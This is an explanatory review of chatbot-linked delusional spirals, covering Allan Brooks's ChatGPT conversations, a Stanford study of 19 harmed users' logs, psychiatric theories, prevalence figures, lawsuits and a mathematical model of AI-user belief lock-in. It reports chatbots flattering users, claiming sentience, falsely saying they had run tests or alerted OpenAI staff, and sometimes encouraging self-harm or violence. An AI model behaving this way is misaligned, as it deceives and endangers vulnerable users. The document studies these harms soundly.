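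At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned the National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of experts. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious his findings were, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT wrote a long explanation of why his brother was mistaken. In the formal models of spirals, outside evidence moves the user's beliefs back towards the truth. Brooks had outside evidence, but he took it to the chatbot, which explained it away. His friends challenged him less, and one of them, Louis, got drawn into the story and admitted to being a little jealous.

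Brooks suspected flattery but, like Torres, who had suspected lies, he took his suspicion to the chatbot itself, which he knew as Lawrence. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and on 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. Some days later he asked if it realised what a "hype man" it had become. It replied, "Guilty as charged, Captain," which comforted him for a moment, and he carried on.

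Brooks stopped believing in his theory after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini, for the second time. Around 17 May, he had described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini had replied that if it worked, he would have one of the greatest minds in history. On 24 May he described the discovery more neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks then spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT conceded that the work was fake. He described the moment as "totally devastating". He later left his job to work for the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from chatbots.

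The newspaper's reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from Brooks's conversation and asked each to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. On 24 May, by contrast, Gemini had received the whole fantastical story in one message, with no earlier conversation to continue, so its different response that day doesn't simply mean it was the more honest system. This fits the suggestion by Ghosh and colleagues that users start separate conversations from an undecided position, though Brooks's first attempt shows that a fresh conversation may not help if the question is leading.

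Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later applied OpenAI's safety tools to one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and told him in 91% that he was unique. Adler also noticed that ChatGPT had claimed to be reporting the case to staff at OpenAI, which it could not do.

### The chat logs of 19 users

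Two cases can't show which features are typical. In March 2026 a team led by Jared Moore at Stanford published the first detailed study of a larger set of logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It examined 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The logs came from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some had answered a public survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few more.

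The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. Some covered flattery, such as attributing cosmic or historical significance to the user. Others covered declarations of love or friendship, delusional claims, signs of mental distress, and responses to thoughts of suicide or violence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context.

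Seven of the researchers checked a sample of 560 messages, and the model matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.57. Human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, scoring 0.61 on a similar measure. Reliability varied widely between codes. The model's kappa was 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so the results for that code mean very little.

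#### What the messages contained

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in at least one of six ways, although the paper's introduction gives a figure above 80%. Some of this sycophancy is fairly innocent, such as the 36.3% of messages that summarised what the user had said to show understanding, as a good listener would. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are harder to excuse. One chatbot assured a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

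Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs, and did so in all but one person's logs. Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and AI sentience was a main topic for nine. Six had invented rituals, such as pasting a message into each new conversation to restore the chatbot's personality.

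The most serious findings rest on few messages, which two researchers checked by hand. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, chatbots discouraged it 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably a confusion with the other figure.)

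#### What came before longer conversations

Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been extremely long. The researchers counted how many messages followed each one in the same conversation, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot declared romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

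The order of messages suggests that the chatbots readily reciprocated users' romantic interest. After a user expressed such interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level. Neither result shows that a chatbot's affection keeps people talking, because a user who is already attached is more likely both to declare love and to continue the conversation, whatever the chatbot replies.

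#### What the sample leaves out

Moore and colleagues chose logs from people who reported harm and dropped those in which they saw no evidence of delusions, so their study can't show how often chatbot users become delusional. It also can't show which chatbot behaviors are dangerous, because it has no comparable logs from people who came to no harm. If ChatGPT told a similar share of unharmed users that their ideas were historic, flattery alone would explain little of the harm in these 19 cases.

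The researchers had no diagnoses and no record of anyone's mental health before the conversations began, and only four people gave their age or sex. Some logs were incomplete. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations in which the researchers could identify the model. They also found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5, which made up another 11.8%, but had too little data to compare the two models. Moore interpreted the logs cautiously, telling Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

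### Psychiatric accounts of the spiral

Psychiatrists have long used the term *folie à deux*, a madness shared by two, for cases in which two people hold the same delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and a chatbot can fall into a similar pattern if the chatbot writes as though it shares the delusion, whether or not it believes anything.

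Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues go quiet when he enters the room. A chatbot that has learned to validate people may say that he is right to trust his instincts. He hears this as an outside opinion from a knowledgeable source that has nothing against him, so he grows more suspicious, and his next message shows it. The chatbot generates its replies from the conversation so far, including that message, so its answers drift in the same direction. Meanwhile, he may feel closer to the chatbot and spend less time with people who could offer an innocent explanation for his colleagues' silence.

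Approval training is only part of the explanation. By learning to predict text, language models also learn to continue whatever pattern a conversation has established, which is why Toner calls chatbots "improv machines". Once Brooks's conversation had become a story about a historic discovery, advice to get some sleep would not have fit the story. So even if a developer stopped the ratings from rewarding flattery, the assistant could still go along with a user's fantasy after several hundred messages.

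Dohnány and colleagues tested the feedback between user and chatbot with 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, while another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. The researchers accept that this is weak evidence about human minds. It may be weak evidence even about how users behave in conversation, since a language model playing a paranoid user is also continuing a pattern in the text.

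Two of the paper's authors treat patients in British mental health clinics and report similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis or mania. They expect the risk to be highest for people with existing conditions. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with social anxiety may prefer a companion who can't reject them. The paper describes many of its proposals as speculative. In particular, there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes someone easier to persuade. One study the paper cites found that belief shifts depended more on how intelligent people thought a chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was.

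A 2026 review by the psychiatrist Marc Augustin and co-authors describes two chatbot behaviours alongside sycophancy. The first is linguistic alignment, the tendency to pick up a user's vocabulary and style, as people also do when building rapport. The second is hyperpersonalisation, in which replies develop the user's own material in ever greater detail. Augustin and his co-authors call the combination an "amplification spiral" and regard all three features as measurable, according to Harrison Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026). In *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, Augustin says that mirroring and personalisation give people the experience of talking "not to a system, but to someone".

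Brooks's case shows why agreement alone may not fully explain delusional spirals. He offered a loose idea about numbers and time, and ChatGPT supplied the applications, the broken encryption, the surveillance and eventually the decoded message from aliens. OpenAI had also recently enabled ChatGPT to recall earlier conversations, so new chats continued the old story. The New York Times noted that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around the time this feature arrived. That is weak evidence that the feature contributed, because ChatGPT was also gaining users and OpenAI was changing the model.

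If Augustin's team is right, making an assistant less agreeable would reduce the danger without removing it, and switching off memory should help separately. Nobody has yet tested this on people at risk. Augustin's team presents the spiral as a hypothesis, and Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create 'Amplification Spiral' that Could Trigger 'AI Psychosis'* reports the team's warning that no published case has established that talking to an AI caused a delusion.

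### How many people are affected

Three figures often come up in discussions of how common the spirals are, and each counts something different.

The Human Line Project has counted almost 300 cases in which people or their relatives came forward, so the total depends on publicity as well as on how many people were harmed. The project's online support group had more than 200 members by January 2026, according to Milton. Michigan Public (2026) describes such members as people with unhealthy emotional attachments to chatbots and people who have had breaks with reality. Most people have never heard of the organisation, so the true number of spirals could be many times higher than the count, but there is no way to work out how much higher.

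OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 490,000 of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had that summer. The estimate counts anyone whose messages show these signs, including people whose psychosis or mania has nothing to do with ChatGPT. If one user in 1,000 were psychotic or manic in an average week for unrelated reasons, and seven in ten of them showed it in their messages, the estimate would be 0.07% even if ChatGPT had harmed no one.

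The estimate could also miss people. A system looking for psychotic symptoms might have missed Brooks, who mostly wrote about mathematics and could have passed for an enthusiastic amateur. Automated detection also produces false positives. In Moore's study, the model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers who read them agreed on only 82.

The third figure comes from an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists in April 2026. Hindustan Times reports that 15% of them said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions, and 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot. These are shares of psychologists, so a psychologist with one such patient counts as much as one with twenty. If each respondent saw 50 patients, and the 15% had one affected patient each, about 180 patients out of 60,000, or 0.3%, would be affected.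 "Distorted thinking" also covers much milder problems than delusions, and the patients all already had a reason to see a psychologist.

Medical records may eventually give better numbers. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Such a review does not rely on press coverage or support groups, but it depends on a patient mentioning the chatbot and a doctor writing it down.

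Measuring how often chatbots cause harm would require comparing similar people who did and did not use them heavily, starting before any of them became ill. As of August 2026, *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper on how chatbot design could affect belief, reports that no formal quantitative evaluation of risk factors across the population is available.

### Other explanations for the cases

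The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected to the Torres story on the day it appeared. He argued that the article has plenty of evidence that ChatGPT reinforced the man's delusions but none that it caused them.

#### An illness already under way

People who become psychotic tend to build their delusions from the technology around them. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio and television. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (2026) makes the same point about networks and devices. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

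The published case histories often fit this explanation. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists earlier proneness to psychosis, unstable mood, isolation and insomnia as common features. Some patients were taking stimulants or drugs for Parkinson's disease that act on the dopamine system, and others had misused drugs. According to the paper, differences in how much time people spend online and how vulnerable they already were probably distort these patterns.

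Torres and Brooks reportedly had no relevant history of mental illness, but that does not rule out a first episode. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks pointed out that he had smoked cannabis for decades without trouble. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

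#### Heavy use as a symptom

Mania makes people sleep less, talk more and take up grand projects. Someone entering a manic episode might well spend ten hours a day with a chatbot, just as a patient before chatbots existed might have filled notebooks or telephoned everyone he knew. The illness would then be causing the long conversations. The same problem affects Moore's finding about longer conversations.

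Detailed logs can help because they show the order of events. ChatGPT was praising Brooks extravagantly within 36 messages, on the first evening, before he had missed any sleep over the theory. The flattery therefore came before the round-the-clock use, though an episode could already have been beginning. Few other published cases include enough of the conversation to check the order.

#### Which cases become known

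The news stories, the support group's count and the academic study partly describe the same people, so they are not three independent confirmations. Journalists look for striking stories, and people who have lived through them also approach journalists. The New York Times found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit. He then helped to build the support group, which supplied logs to Moore's team, which thanks him in its paper for connecting the researchers with participants. Some of those participants had already appeared in the press.

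Selection probably also explains some of the apparent differences between products. Most reported cases involve ChatGPT, but it had many times more users than its competitors in 2025.

#### Cases in which the chatbot made a difference

These explanations account less well for the content of the spirals. Illness could make someone receptive to the idea that he had broken the world's encryption, but ChatGPT told Brooks that it had run the tests and that they had succeeded. It made a series of specific false claims to him, even as he kept asking whether they were true. The logs are good evidence that ChatGPT shaped what he believed and helped sustain the belief.

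The way Brooks's belief ended also suggests that some spirals are closer to deception than to illness. The DSM-5 defines a delusion as a belief that resists conflicting evidence, and Brooks gave up his theory within about an hour of getting a clear answer from a source he trusted. But he had held on to it for days despite his brother's objections and the silence of every expert, so the definition doesn't settle his case.

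Stevie Chancellor, a co-author of Moore's study, considers the explanations compatible. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* she says that AI can spark the downward spiral without creating the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. Chatbots have very probably made some people's episodes worse or longer, but no one has proven that they have caused psychosis in anyone who would otherwise have stayed well.

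### The lawsuits

In November 2025 two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Brooks, too, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, with a lawyer from the Tech Justice Law Project. He alleges that they released GPT-4o after inadequate safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". He wants damages, warning labels, independent audits, and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. In March 2026, when Milton's article appeared, OpenAI had not yet filed a defence. The company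 called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. By June it had discontinued GPT-4o, which Hindustan Times describes as the subject of several lawsuits over delusions, suicides and a homicide.

These complaints are allegations. A court could decide that OpenAI's design choices harmed Brooks without addressing the broader question psychiatrists are asking, which is how many other users they harmed. The lawsuits may still help researchers if they make internal test results public. Moore's team could study only logs that users chose to share, and has asked companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on suspected harm, including borderline cases.

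### From extreme cases to ordinary users

Dohnány and colleagues think that belief amplification probably affects the wider population in subtler ways. The extreme cases don't show whether this is true, because the same reports could appear if chatbots had a large effect on a few susceptible people and none on everyone else, or if they had a small effect on everybody that became visible only in people who were already close to delusion.

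A small shift across a whole population can make rare outcomes much more common. Suppose that susceptibility to outlandish beliefs follows a bell curve, and that people spiral if they are more than 3 standard deviations above the original average. About 1.3 people in 1,000 would spiral. If chatbots moved everyone up by 0.2 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves, the number would rise to about 2.6 in 1,000. The curve and the threshold are invented, but they show how severe cases could nearly double even if the average effect were as modest as in the experiments.

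The first possibility also has some support. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*, summarising Hill's investigation, says that ChatGPT behaves normally with the vast majority of users but can become harmful with susceptible ones. In earlier simulations by Williams and colleagues, models likewise learned to manipulate only the users who rewarded it. Newer models may also differ from those in most of the published cases. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow their escalation.

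Most conversations lack the conditions that recur in the severe cases. Torres and Brooks spent weeks on a single subject, with a chatbot that had taken on a role in the story, and they had no quick way to test what it said. Someone who asks for help with a tax return will soon find out if the answer is wrong. In everyday use, similar problems are more likely to arise with questions about other people, where the chatbot has only one side of the story and the facts stay uncertain. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic examined a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy most often in requests for relationship advice. Claude sometimes agreed, on the user's word alone, that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic measured Claude's replies, not what users went on to believe, but a person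 who isn't ill can mistakenly believe that a colleague is in love with them, and that belief could do damage.

The severe cases also resemble one another more than they would if chatbots only returned what each user brought. All 19 people in Moore's study treated their chatbot as sentient at some point, and about half had made supposed breakthroughs in science. Milton describes other members of the support group who believed they had found a grand unified theory of physics or a new account of the Big Bang. Some of this similarity must come from selection, and some from films and books that the users all knew. But people who had never met were also talking to the same few models, mostly GPT-4o, and its own stock of stories about awakening machines and unrecognised geniuses may have supplied part of their beliefs.

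## A mathematical model of beliefs shared between an AI and its users

A chatbot can give similar ideas to people who don't know each other, and it can also pass ideas between them. Qiu and colleagues model this exchange mathematically. In their model, the AI learns what its users believe, combines their beliefs and tells everyone the result. Even though the AI doesn't flatter anyone, the group can become permanently certain of something false, because the AI and the users both treat evidence they supplied earlier as new when it comes back to them.

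### How the same evidence counts twice

Suppose 100 people want to know the depth of a lake. Each day, every person and the AI measure it once with a weighted line. Their readings vary independently around the true depth, with a standard deviation of one metre.

Each participant holds a private belief, which is the average of their own readings, and an aggregate belief, which also takes in what others have told them. Others can see only the aggregate belief. Each belief has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which expresses how confident the holder is. Since all the readings are equally reliable, we can count precision in readings, so a precision of 50 is the confidence of someone who has taken 50 independent readings.

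Every day, participants add a new reading to their private record, then combine that record with the aggregate beliefs that others held the day before. They don't necessarily accept those beliefs at face value. A number *w*ᵢⱼ gives participant *i*'s trust in participant *j*, and it multiplies *j*'s precision. At 0.1, a belief that claims 50 readings counts as five. At 1 it counts in full, and above 1 participant *i* trusts *j* more than herself. Together these numbers form the trust matrix, **W**. With *p* for private precision, *q* for aggregate precision, *m* for the private average and ν for the aggregate belief, the rule is

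*q*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *p*ᵢ(*t*+1) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ(*t*)

νᵢ(*t*+1) = [*p*ᵢ(*t*+1) *m*ᵢ(*t*+1) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ(*t*) νⱼ(*t*)] / *q*ᵢ(*t*+1)

The first line adds up confidence, and the second averages the beliefs, weighted by confidence. With full trust, this is the correct way to combine independent sources. In the human-AI version, the AI's trust in each user is λ₁, which represents how strongly the AI learns from people's preferences. Each user's trust in the AI is λ₂, and users never talk to each other.

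But the sources are not independent. Suppose a single user and an AI trust each other fully, so both trusts are 1. On day 2 the user adds the AI's first reading to her own two and claims a precision of 3, which is correct. By then the AI also claims 3, but one of its three readings is hers. On day 3 she adds all three to her own three and claims 6, although only five different readings have reached her. The AI makes the same mistake about her, and the errors compound. The table shows her claimed precision at three levels of mutual trust.

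| Day | Different readings behind her belief | Trust of ½ each way | Trust of 1 | Trust of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.3 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.1 | 15 | 57 |
| 10 | 19 | 18 | 55 | 2,036 |

When trust is ½, the discount happens to cancel most of the double counting. When trust is 2, her confidence more than doubles every day, though she adds only one reading a day to her private record.

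The economics paper *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models this error in groups of people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In such a group, a person's influence depends on both how accurate and how well connected they are. An AI that talks to everyone is about as well connected as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that both developers and users make this error, developers by treating human feedback as though the AI had not influenced it, and users by treating the AI as an independent third party.

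### The threshold for lock-in

Whether confidence runs away depends on the spectral radius of the trust matrix, ρ. This is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, and it gives the factor by which circulating confidence eventually multiplies at each step. With one AI and *N* − 1 users,

ρ = √((*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂)

A message takes two steps to travel from the AI to the users and back, so each round trip multiplies confidence by ρ², which equals (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

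According to the theorem, if ρ is above 1, at least one participant's aggregate belief has zero probability of converging to the truth. If ρ is below 1, every aggregate belief converges to the truth with probability 1. For one AI and its users, no aggregate belief converges to the truth when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, and all of them do when it is 1 or less.

The paper's main text uses the symbol for the private average in these statements. That must be a mistake, because an average of independent readings always approaches the true value, whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the appendix tracks the error in the aggregate belief, as the statements above do.

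With 100 users, lock-in requires 100λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, so it is enough for each side to trust the other at just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since both sides could discount each other's claims almost tenfold and still lock in. With one user, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. At full mutual trust (a trust of 1 in the table), the user becomes overconfident but still approaches the truth. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of delusional spirals in a single conversation. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues attribute those spirals to an assistant that adapts its replies to the user.

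In the paper's numerical simulations, runs with a product of 0.9 approached the truth. Runs with a product of exactly 1 also tended towards it, but with too much confidence, and all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 settled on false values.

With more users, less trust is needed for confidence to compound, because the AI adds up the confidence of all its users. Suppose all the trusts are 0.11, which makes ρ equal to 1.1. On day 10 the AI claims a precision of about 395, well below the 1,010 readings that the group has taken, because the AI and its users discount each other's confidence so heavily. But each private record gains only one reading a day, while the circulating confidence grows by about 10% a day in the long run. The AI's claim exceeds the actual number of readings from day 19. By day 100 it claims 8.3 million readings, when the group has taken 10,100. A user who accepts only 11% of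 that claim still gives it the weight of about 900,000 readings, against 100 of her own.

### How wrong the group ends up

In the theorem, a belief counts as false if it does not settle on the exact truth, however small the error. A group that forever put the depth of a 40-metre lake at 40.01 metres would hold a false belief in this sense. The paper does not calculate the likely size of the error, but its equations determine it. The figures below come from a separate algebraic calculation based on those equations.

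Early readings have the most time to circulate, so they gain the most weight. In the long run, a reading counts for less by a factor of ρ for each day that it arrives later. (With a single AI the weight actually drops by ρ² every two days, which comes to the same rate.) Readings with weights 1, 1/ρ, 1/ρ² and so on contain as much information as a smaller number of equally weighted ones. The usual formula for that number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

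(1 + 1/ρ + 1/ρ² + …)² / (1 + 1/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ + …) = (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1)

At ρ = 1.1, the group's belief is only about as accurate as 21 days of readings could make it, no matter how many years the group keeps measuring.

Each day, the AI's reading counts roughly ten times as much as any one user's, because all 100 users pass it on. The 101 participants therefore provide about as much information as 60 equally weighted ones. Over 21 days, this is equivalent to 1,260 readings, whose average has a standard deviation of 1/√1,260, or 0.028 metres. The group would typically be wrong by about 3 centimetres, while the AI's claimed precision on day 100 would imply an error of a fraction of a millimetre.

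A user who ignored everyone else would have to measure the lake daily for about three and a half years to match that accuracy. So the locked-in belief may be far more accurate than any estimate its holders could soon have reached alone, and they could have good reason to rely on it. But the group could have done much better by counting every reading once, which would have brought the error down to 3 centimetres in under two weeks and to 1 centimetre by day 100.

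More trust makes the error larger, because fewer days count:

| Users | Trust each way | ρ | Days that count | Typical error, in standard deviations of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 21 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.43 |

Some rows have a range because the AI's belief keeps alternating between two values, one on odd days and one on even days. This happens because its messages take two days to go out and come back. With 100 fully trusting users, a third of the weight on every other day falls on the AI's own first reading, which all the users have sent back to it.

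The proof in the appendix uses different weights, which shrink so fast that far fewer days would matter. But the proof's update rule implies the slower decline used here. The theorem holds either way, because later readings cannot cancel the early errors.

#### Better evidence that arrives too late

The group's loss of the ability to learn is more serious than a 3-centimetre error in the depth of a lake. Suppose everyone switches from lines to sonar on day 101, and the sonar is ten times as accurate, so that each new reading is worth 100 old ones. If everyone counted each reading once, the sonar would account for 99% of the evidence by day 200. In the locked-in group at ρ = 1.1, all the sonar readings that anyone ever takes receive a combined weight of less than 1%.

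The error also grows if people's early mistakes are alike. The theorem assumes independent errors, which largely cancel out across 100 users. If every line sold that year had its marks a metre out, and the shops replaced them all after 20 days, the group would remain about 85 centimetres wrong permanently, because the first 20 days hold 85% of the weight. Ordinary averaging would have cut the error to 10 centimetres by day 200. This scenario is closer to the paper's example of geocentrism, where the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction.

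When a question has only two possible answers, a group also cannot be nearly right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the theory, describes work by Bohren and Hauser on people with biases such as neglecting the correlation between sources. A group with these biases can settle on the wrong action, disagree permanently or switch back and forth forever, even when it receives enough information for rational people to learn the truth.

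### What depends on the assumptions

#### Trust that stays high

Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, and note that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI likewise gave its 100 users combined the same weight as one equal, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves, no matter how many more users were added. The paper doesn't estimate how much a real assistant and its users trust each other, so we can't tell from it which side of the threshold ChatGPT is on.

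The appendix extends the theorem to trust that differs between users and varies over time. It replaces (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ with the sum, over all users, of the AI's trust in the user times the user's trust in the AI. That sum must exceed 1 by some fixed margin at every step, and the trust levels must change only slightly between steps. The extension therefore covers slow changes in users' trust, but not a sudden loss of trust, such as after a scandal.

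The group would escape lock-in if trust fell far enough. If every trust fell from 0.11 to 0.05 after day 100, ρ would drop to 0.5 and the inflated confidence would halve each day. By the same kind of calculation as before, it would make up less than half of the weight in the AI's belief after 14 days, and under 1% after 20. The group recovers this quickly because every participant keeps a separate record of their own observations, and the equations start again from that record each day. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while trust stays high enough. Real users may recover less well, since few people can separate what they observed for themselves from what a chatbot told them.

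Users could also avoid lock-in without distrusting the AI very much. If each user always gives half the weight to her private record, however confident the AI sounds, she takes in only half of any error it passes on. The error then shrinks each time it passes between the AI and its users, while their private records improve, so the whole group converges to the truth. Lock-in happens when the AI's confidence grows until people give their own evidence no weight. Discounting that confidence by a constant factor does not prevent this.

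According to the paper, human fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from humans both pull a group away from lock-in, but it leaves open how they interact with the feedback loop. If they only add evidence, they don't change the threshold, because ρ depends on trust and not on the quality of anyone's readings. The AI in these equations already takes its own readings, and the group still locks in. Good early evidence would reduce the error. After that, fact-checking would have little effect unless it lowered people's trust in the AI or the AI's reliance on its users.

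#### Retraining at every step

In the lake example, the AI learns from its users every day, but developers may retrain less often. The same algebra applies if the AI retrains every 100 days and repeats the same belief in between. Each cycle still multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the threshold stays the same, but far more evidence influences the belief before it hardens. With trusts of 0.11, about 1,050 days of readings would count instead of 21, and the typical error would fall from 3 centimetres to less than half a centimetre.

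Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, also find that slow updating is safer, though the error in their model has a different source. Participants each receive only one piece of evidence, at the start. They then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and of an AI, which itself blends its past output with a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs. Nobody grows more confident, and everyone ends up agreeing. The error comes from giving some people's evidence too much weight.

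In the main version of the model, the population has a majority and a minority, each talking mostly among themselves. The designer chooses how much the AI learns from each group, without knowing exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of choices improves learning compared with having no AI under all the conditions considered, but if it updates too fast, practically no choice does. A designer therefore can't count on a fast AI to help, though it doesn't always make learning worse. The proof assumes strong segregation. For a majority three times the size of the minority, people must be more than six times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, and the range of possible values for this ratio must extend beyond sixty.

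#### No conversation between people

Talking to friends might seem to protect people from an AI's mistakes, but in the equations of Qiu and colleagues it makes lock-in easier. If each user's trust in other people adds up to *c*, a short calculation turns the condition into

*c* + (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

A user who trusts each of five friends by 0.1 has a *c* of 0.5. With 100 such users, lock-in can happen once trust between each user and the AI is just over 0.07, instead of 0.1. The friends also repeat one another's evidence, and nobody tracks where it came from.

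The condition can hold even without an AI. A hundred people who each trust every one of the other 99 by slightly more than 0.01 would meet it and lock in. This counts against the theorem as an account of real life, because groups of that size have always existed and sometimes change their minds when new evidence arrives. Presumably people discount claims they have heard before, or remember who told them what. An AI could weaken those habits by merging many sources into one answer, but the theorem assumes that people have no such habits.

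In the rival model, conversation itself causes error, because a segregated majority hears its own views repeated and gains too much influence. An AI can correct this, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if both groups rely on it equally, it worsens learning when it gives the majority too much weight in training. For a majority of 75%, this happens above 90% of the training weight, and the error then grows as the groups become more separate. Several local systems, each trained on the people who know most about one topic, work better. They improve learning on every topic compared with having no AI, even when they update quickly.

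#### Users who never suspect the loop

Suppose every user realises that the AI has learned from her, and subtracts her own contribution from what it tells her. With only one user, this removes the loop. With 100 users, it lowers the critical product only from 100λ₁λ₂ to 99λ₁λ₂, because the other 99 have also been repeating what the AI told them. To correct for that, she would have to know how much of everyone else's belief came from the AI. The warned users in Chandra's simulations, by contrast, could learn about flattery from their own conversations.

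The AI is better placed to break the loop. If it could remove its own contribution from each user's report, inflated confidence would never return to it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small language models could learn a similar skill. The models read sets of invented reports and answered a yes-or-no question. Each report was labelled as a new observation or a repetition of an earlier one.

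After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repetitions that contained no new evidence shifted the models' answers by the equivalent of a move from 50% to about 74%. The researchers then trained the models to keep their answers constant when a report only repeated old evidence. This training reduced the shift to the equivalent of a move from 50% to about 53%, and the models still responded to new observations about as accurately as before. In a further test, simulated people repeated the AI's claims more often when it sounded more confident, and the new training reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%.

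So an AI that knows where each report came from can avoid counting users' repetition of its own claims as evidence. But the researchers supplied that history in every prompt, and they treat discovering it as a separate problem. They also tested how the models interpret a set of reports, not how a developer retrains on millions of conversations. Few of the people in those conversations will mention that they first heard an idea from a chatbot, and some will have forgotten.

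## Whether people's ideas are becoming less varied

If an AI and its users pass the same views back and forth, the range of views should narrow long before anyone can show that a false belief has locked in. Researchers have looked for this narrowing in simulated groups, in logs of real ChatGPT conversations, and in text written by models and people.

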